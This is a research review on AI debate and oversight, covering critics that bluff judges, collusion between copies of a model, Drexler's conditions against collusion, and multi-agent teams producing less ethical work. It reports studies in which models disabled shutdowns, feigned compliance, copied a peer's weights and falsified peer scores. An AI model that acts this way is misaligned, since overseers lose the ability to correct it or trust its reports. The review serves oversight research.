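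Accuracy could improve while the verdicts got worse because training of this kind typically compares several attempts at the same problem, so Alice learns from how much more reward a right answer gets than a wrong one. Suppose the critic's bluster leads the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct work, but Alice is still three times as likely to be accepted when she is right. This difference would disappear if the critic deceived the judge equally often whether Alice was right or wrong, but some of it remains if the critic deceives the judge slightly less often when she is right.

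Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to the starting point. The Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their explanation of the results is plausible, because a critic with few real faults to find, and few tokens to use in looking for them, has more to gain from bluffing.

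I would give at least as much weight to the judge and the word limit.

The other team's main judge was a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and its critic didn't have DeepMind's limit of 50 to 150 words. In the DeepMind runs, Bob's bluffing was worst when the researchers weakened the judge, and he took over completely when they didn't limit the length of his critiques. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also speaks last in the ordinary DeepMind debate. The two experiments differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

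### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-*N*, a cheaper substitute for training, and reached a different conclusion. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the chance that each solution was right. The researchers could then imitate a stronger Alice by favouring the solutions with the highest estimates, and a stronger Bob by favouring the critiques that lowered the estimates most. Generating this text cost about $500 per question, so they used only 28 questions in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

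On the coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best without a critique lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this, but replacing it with the most damaging of ten made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three subjects. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique mostly did not. This suggests that Bob is useful mainly as a source of second opinions and has little need to be a determined opponent.

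One of their examples shows why a more damaging critique isn't always better. A program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. In the weaker critique, the critic miscalculated a small case and found that the formula gave the right value, and the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59%. In the stronger critique, the critic claimed that the formula gave 6 for this case and that the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true value is actually 5, because the walker starts in the middle of a row of three points, reaches one end in a single step, and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other end. The judge rejected a faulty program because of a false calculation, and a critic could just as easily use one against a program that works.

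Arcadia Alignment's result conflicts with preliminary runs at DeepMind, in which a fixed critic left Alice no better off than no critic did. The most likely reason is that training pushes Alice further than best-of-*N* does. Best-of-*N* can only select from what a model already writes, one question at a time, while training can discover a trick, possibly one that a fixed critic can't counter, and apply it to every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that training the critic may start to help once Alice has learned to exploit an untrained one. Its critics also had no private reasoning, so they often listed several imaginary flaws before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them.

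Neither group has settled the question. Kenton and colleagues say little about their runs with a fixed critic, and Arcadia Alignment's intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit. A direct test would be to train Alice twice with the same judge and word limit, once against a frozen copy of the starting model and once against a Bob who learns alongside her.

### Better rules don't guarantee better play

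A more carefully designed debate might reward bluffing less, but debaters can still learn to game it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two small Llama models to play prover–estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's sub-claims. In theory, honest play wins if the protocol's assumptions hold, but the trained models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information.

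Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the training method. A proof that honest play is an equilibrium doesn't establish that small adjustments to a model's weights will reach that equilibrium. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But the experiment is weak evidence about larger models, because theirs had one billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

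### Noticing the problem without an answer key

Developers most need debate for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research, but they can't calculate the MCC for those tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest using the judgments of a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. That should help, but it may not be reliable. Zhou reports that a judge with 14 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards, so a larger judge can share the blind spots that a model learns to exploit in training.

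Zhou had more success when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given. This cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. However, the method works only when the judge can solve the problem itself, and a developer with such a judge would have less need for debate.

She could also mix problems with known answers into the training tasks, withhold the answers from the judge, and calculate the MCC on those problems alone. Tricks that work on a judge carry over easily from one problem to another, so many of them should show up on these problems. She would still need people to read a sample of the debates to catch tricks specific to the open-ended tasks, looking for signs such as a solution that impersonates the judge or a critic that has stopped conceding.

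## Do copies of one model behave like rivals?

A critic helps an overseer only if it can see the other side's mistakes and has a reason to expose them. Both conditions are doubtful when the critic is a copy of the component it criticizes, as Bob was of Alice in the DeepMind experiment. Copies may overlook the same mistakes. They may also *collude*, acting together against the principal's interest when they are meant to be rivals.

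### How an inspector can become useless

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, revised 1986) models collusion between a supervisor and the person he supervises. In its simplest example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal can't tell which ones when they arrive. She hires an inspector to test a sample and report the faults, but he can report fewer than he found.

If the worker cannot secretly pay the inspector, the principal can pay the inspector a fixed wage, which leaves him no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when the inspector reports more faults. This fails if secret payments are possible, because the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and then split it. The principal learns nothing from the report and would do better without an inspector.

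To get honest reports, the principal has to outbid the worker, who can offer the inspector secret favours to hide faults. Suppose each proven fault costs the worker 100. He would give up as much as 100 to hide it, but secret favours are risky and awkward, so the inspector may value them at only 60. The principal then has to pay at least 60 for each fault the inspector proves. If she paid much more than 100, the worker and inspector might profit by making faulty parts on purpose.

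If the inspector proves a fault in one batch out of five, these rewards average 12 per batch. She can reduce his fixed wage, but not by the full 12, because Tirole assumes that supervisors dislike uncertain pay. The inspector must also be unable to invent faults, or he will collect rewards for false reports. An AI monitor that earns reward for catching misconduct has the same incentive to report misconduct that didn't happen.

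The principal could instead lower the penalty for faults, which would make bribes smaller but also give the worker less reason to be careful. Or she could tie the inspector's pay to independent evidence of quality, such as customers' complaints. Similarly, a developer can check a monitor on tasks with known answers.

The favours don't have to involve money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen usually sided with their workers. Long working relationships make such bargains easier to keep. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organizations hire outside consultants, move civil servants between posts and rely on impersonal rules. An AI developer can go further by erasing the components' memories after every task.

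### What would components gain by colluding?

In the DeepMind debates, Alice's reward and Bob's always added up to 1, apart from penalties for long critiques. If Bob hid a flaw and Alice's reward rose from 0.25 to 1, his would fall by the same 0.75, so their total would not change. A single model playing both roles also can't raise its total reward by going easy on itself. The pair could still gain by doing less computation if training penalized it.

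Other designs leave more room for collusion. In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, both sides could win if the critic agreed with an answer and the judge then accepted it. Training both sides under that rule might teach them to agree on wrong answers that the judge would accept.

Sellers in a market can also gain by cooperating. Suppose two of them make the same product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other sells, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If each sells only 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18.

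*Institutional AI* (2026) tested language model agents in simulated markets of this kind and rated how severely they colluded, with 4 as the worst tier. Without rules, the average was 3.1, and about half the runs reached tier 4. Written rules against collusion lowered the average only to 3.0, while a public system of rules with enforced penalties lowered it to 1.8. A developer who wants her components to compete should therefore check whether they could all earn more by competing less, instead of relying on telling them to compete.

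### Would many different AI systems collude?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers could get trustworthy answers from AI systems far more capable than people without trusting any single system. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the DeepMind debates.

| | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Alice and Bob |
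|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme survives | The scheme fails | Bob alone can expose Alice |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same weights, opposed rewards |
| Communication | Free | Limited | Bob sees Alice's solution but not her private reasoning |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and mostly hidden | Separate debates, but long training together |
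| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | One model learns both roles |

Drexler points out that developers have other reasons to choose the conditions that discourage collusion. Different systems propose a wider range of answers, separate critics catch more errors, and fixed models without memory give more stable results. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he applies the idea to large projects, where some AI systems would compete to propose plans and others would look for problems. People would choose a plan, and specialized agents would carry it out while other systems monitored them.

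Sceptics reply that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate if doing so benefits them all, perhaps even without communicating. A system that can predict another's behaviour can keep quiet whenever it expects the other to do the same, and a copy of itself should be the easiest system to predict.

Giving the systems exactly opposite aims would remove any gain from cooperation. But a developer chooses the rewards, and training on them may produce a model with different aims. Two systems could compete for reward while both aiming to avoid shutdown. Training systems to catch each other's deceptions would also teach them a lot about how to deceive.

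One answer to the sceptics is that a system risks being replaced if another exposes its deception, so each has a reason to report the other first. This should work better between different models than between copies of one model. A developer who catches one copy deceiving her may well retire the model both copies run on, so a copy that wants to survive has little to gain by reporting the other.

Drexler proposes design principles but reports no experiments. Even if the principles work for a large and varied group of AI systems, they are much less reassuring for a debate between two copies of one model.

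### Models sometimes protect each other

Some models shield other AI systems even without a reward for doing so. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models were told about past dealings with another AI system, the peer, but were never asked to protect it. All eight sometimes tried to prevent a shutdown. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply or tried to copy the peer's weights elsewhere. They did this more often for peers that had cooperated with them, in some cases up to 99% of the time. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models grading their peers sometimes falsified the scores when they thought nobody was watching.

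*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the main findings with five of these models. It also found no significant difference between how models treated an AI system facing shutdown and a human employee facing dismissal. The behaviour may therefore reflect a general reluctance to harm a colleague more than loyalty among AI systems. Either explanation poses a similar problem for oversight, because a critic that avoids harming a colleague may not report its mistakes.

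A peer isn't necessarily a copy, so these findings don't establish that models favour copies of themselves. A developer could test that by giving a critic the same faulty work several times, attributed in turn to a copy, a different model and a person. She could also avoid telling the critic what will happen to the component under review, because a critic that doesn't know its report could lead to a shutdown has less reason to falsify it.

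### Copies can miss the same mistakes without colluding

Drexler's argument that one defector can ruin a deception depends on the critics making different mistakes. Suppose each of ten critics misses a certain flaw 70% of the time. If they err independently, all ten miss it only about 3% of the time. If they are copies that always respond alike, all ten miss it 70% of the time. Copies usually vary a little from one attempt to the next, so the real figure should be in between.

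Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, use a model of firms to show how much a team can gain from having different strengths. In their example, a firm needs both coding and writing. If its members' average skills are *y*₁ and *y*₂, its competence is

*L* = 2/(1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂).

This formula gives a low competence score when either skill is weak. A specialist coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a team of six such coders. Replacing three of them with writers who have the opposite scores makes both team averages 5, which raises the team's competence to 5.

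Similarly, adding copies of a model adds more of the same strengths and leaves its weaknesses in place. The formula is an assumption about production, not a measurement of AI critics. Using different models may help less than the formula implies, because the models in a jury still share some errors even when they come from different families.

### How components differ from division managers

Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervising model can't see everything that the agents under it know. Each agent has its own context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It is hard to predict what an agent will do by examining its weights. An agent's explanation of a decision may also leave out much of the reasoning behind it. The supervisor could try to read every step, but that would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

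Better tests beforehand help if an agent hides what kind of agent it is, while monitoring or rewards based on results help if it hides what it does while working. A developer who relies on one model to supervise others also faces the problem Tirole described, that the supervisor may side with those it supervises.

The problem of hidden information therefore applies to AI as well as to firms, but the research on influence costs applies only in part, because AI components differ from division managers in at least four ways.

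Unlike competing managers, the components of an AI system may share weights. A judge who can't check claims will reward exaggeration whether or not the rivals are copies. Powell's remedy of discounting every claim may work even better with copies, since they probably exaggerate by similar amounts. But Milgrom and Roberts's case for competing advocates is weaker, because it requires at least one advocate to have the evidence that would correct the judge, and copies may all lack it.

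Unlike a firm, which can't choose what its managers enjoy, a developer sets her components' rewards. Lazear's warning about sabotage still applies, because the incentive to sabotage depends only on the gap between the rewards for winning and losing. A developer can narrow that gap more freely than a firm can, because components can't quit. Scharfstein and Stein's point about a self-interested chief executive also applies if the judge is a model with its own reward. But predictions that people will avoid hard work apply to components only if their training penalizes effort.

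Components don't have careers or offers from other employers. Scharfstein and Stein's explanation of why weak divisions get extra capital doesn't apply to them, because it depends on a manager who can threaten to leave. Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts's prediction that people lobby harder when they fear for their jobs may still apply, because components may sometimes act as if they had something to lose. Potter and colleagues found that models resisted their own shutdown, and did so more strongly when a peer was present.

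A developer can easily copy and reset components. She can rerun a contest without the rivals' claims and see whether the verdict changes, so limiting their influence should be easier for her than for a firm. But copying also makes it easy to add rivals, and in the contests that Inderst and colleagues describe, more rivals use up more of the prize's value in competing for it. That result holds only if components' efforts reduce their own payoffs. Otherwise the developer pays for the extra computation, and nothing in the contest limits how much the components use.

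### Can copies work together well enough to collude?

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organizations become harder to run as they grow. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand off work, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one model might avoid all three problems. They represent information the same way, can pass on an entire working file instead of a summary, and can pursue a common objective.

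In the paper's illustrative example, a firm of *m* members produces

*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

per member, where *c* measures how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net cost of working with more colleagues. If *c* is below 1, output per member is highest when the firm has

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

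members. With *c* at 0.75, the example's value for human specialists, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once *c* passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little ad hoc, but it illustrates how a modest improvement in coordination could lead to much larger teams.

Current agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of language models failed on 41–87% of benchmark tasks, partly because they lost information in handoffs and didn't check their work properly. In another study, adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on plans whose steps had to happen in order. Imas and colleagues also report that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately. Yet in July 2026, agents under test coordinated without authorization.

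Today's agents are poor at teamwork, which probably makes it harder for them to sustain a complicated deception together. But developers have strong commercial reasons to improve that teamwork, and agents that can hand over work without losing information could also hand over a plan to mislead an overseer. Simple forms of collusion need hardly any coordination, since a critic can collude just by keeping quiet.

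### What happens when agents cooperate

A team without rivalry can still be unsafe. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in 12 tasks. Ten tasks required a business proposal, such as a plan to make a bank's loans more profitable, and were based on cases in which American regulators had penalized a company. The other two required software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, an unethical choice could improve the business result.

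The consulting teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. In the software teams, a project manager divided up the work and programmers approved one another's code. Seven models from different companies graded the proposals, because earlier research had found that language models favour their own writing. A developer who uses a copy of a model to judge that model's work can expect the same bias.

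Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethics. Shen and colleagues measured ethics against the model developer's published principles. On the consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the teams' work less ethical.

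One cause was the division of labour. An agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, rarely considered whether the whole plan was ethical. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation promising to limit misinformation while another wrote code that put the most suspect articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

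Simple review did not close the gap. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved a colleague's code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one case, a programmer who had designed a more balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation. In the consulting teams, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to them.

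A newer model narrowed the gap on some tasks. The table gives the teams' score minus the single agents' score, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

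The gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, while the two GPT models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

Shen and colleagues found that agents with a shared goal can fail to correct each other. They deliberately left out competing agents, so their results don't show that rivals would do better. A critic rewarded for finding violations would have less reason to defer to the other agents, but it might still miss what they missed, or invent violations.

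The same 12 tasks could help distinguish these possibilities. A developer could give every team an extra agent that sees the whole assignment and reports directly to the judge. This agent would be a cooperative reviewer in some teams, a copy rewarded for each violation it proves in others, and a different model with the same reward in the rest. If the rewarded copy found more real violations than the cooperative reviewer, rivalry would explain the improvement. If only the different model found more, the copies' shared blind spots would be the more likely problem.
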